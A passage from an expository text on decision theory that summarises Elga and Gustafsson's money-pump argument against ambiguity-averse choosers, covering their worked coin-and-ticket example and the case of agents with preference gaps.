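- The agent finds the bet on heads at least as good as the bet on U. Since these now pay the same as the bet against U and the bet against heads, it finds the bet against U at least as good as the bet against heads. It does so after "same" too, although it now prefers the bet against heads.

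Either way, the agent has a preference that it knows it will lose, no matter what it learns. Elga and Gustafsson compare this to work by Eva and Stern, who use a statement of the same form to derive dilation itself from similarly weak assumptions.

### From the reversal to the pump

The second part of the argument adds the assumptions that the agent always prefers an act to any souring of it, and that if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers some slightly soured version of X to Y. This excludes agents for whom ambiguity only breaks ties. The argument also assumes that the agent is a sophisticated chooser and that it chooses rationally at every point it can reach without making a mistake.

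In the coin case, a Γ-maximin chooser values a ticket that pays $10 on heads at $5. A ticket that pays $10 if U is true has a lowest expected value of $1. After either answer, both tickets have a lowest expected value of $1. Suppose the agent starts with the heads ticket and a debt of ten cents. It can pay another ten cents to keep the ticket and avoid hearing the answer. Otherwise, it will hear the answer and can then swap both its ticket and its debt for the ticket on U.

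| Prospect | Lowest expected value before the answer | Lowest expected value after either answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket, ten cents owed | 4.90 | 0.90 |
| Heads ticket, twenty cents paid or owed | 4.80 | 0.80 |
| Ticket on U | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the answer, the agent would swap, because 1.00 is more than 0.90. It foresees this at the start, when the ticket on U is worth far less to it than a heads ticket minus twenty cents. So it pays the extra ten cents, and would have paid anything up to $3.90, although it could have kept its original position by declining every offer.

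Paying ends the series, so the tree is BI-terminating and we can argue by contradiction. If hearing the answer were rational, the agent would reach the later choice without a mistake and choose rationally there, taking the ticket on U. But it prefers paying to ending up with that ticket, so hearing the answer would not be rational. This argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after an irrational choice. It also shows that foresight doesn't always protect ambiguity-averse agents from dominated outcomes, even if it does in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example.

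Elga and Gustafsson build a different decision tree for choosers without foresight. The agent starts with the ticket on U and ten cents, which together have a lowest value of 1.10. It can swap these for the heads ticket with ten cents owed, and after hearing the answer it can swap that for the ticket on U. A myopic or naive chooser makes both swaps and ends up with its original ticket but without the ten cents.

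A defender of ambiguity aversion could reject Learning Elimination and let lost possibilities count, or could choose resolutely. A follower of Nehring could deny that a rational agent needs one ranking for every context. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that using the pump to show irrationality also requires a proof that suitable agents without ambiguity sensitivity can't fall into such pumps, and an answer to the general objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

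### Agents that leave some bets unranked

The proof doesn't directly cover agents with preference gaps, and Elga and Gustafsson don't claim that it does. It relies on completeness, which implies that after "different", the agent finds one of the two bets at least as good as the other. An agent with a gap between the bets finds neither at least as good as the other, so neither half of the proof applies.

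The agent that follows maximality may not satisfy the first premise. It values the ticket on U at anywhere from $1 to $9, so it has a preferential gap between that ticket and the heads ticket, which is worth $5. It has imprecise credences but isn't ambiguity-averse in Elga and Gustafsson's sense.

This agent also fares better in the same tree. After "same", both tickets pay in the same cases, so it swaps and saves ten cents. After "different", it has a gap and may swap or not. Hearing the answer therefore leads to either the ticket on U or a plan worth $4.95 that swaps only after "same". Paying to avoid the answer leaves the agent with $4.80. It prefers $4.95 to $4.80 and has a gap between $4.80 and the ticket on U, so precaution forbids it to pay. If the agent would flip a fair coin to choose after "different", hearing the answer is worth between about $2.98 and $6.98, and under the lottery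 rule the agent may pay to avoid it or not.

Together with Gustafsson's separate arguments against gaps, the result is meant to show that an agent can't safely be sensitive to ambiguity, whether it ranks all its options or leaves some unranked. But the two sets of arguments aren't equally strong, because the Precaution Money Pump depends on stronger assumptions about how the agent chooses.
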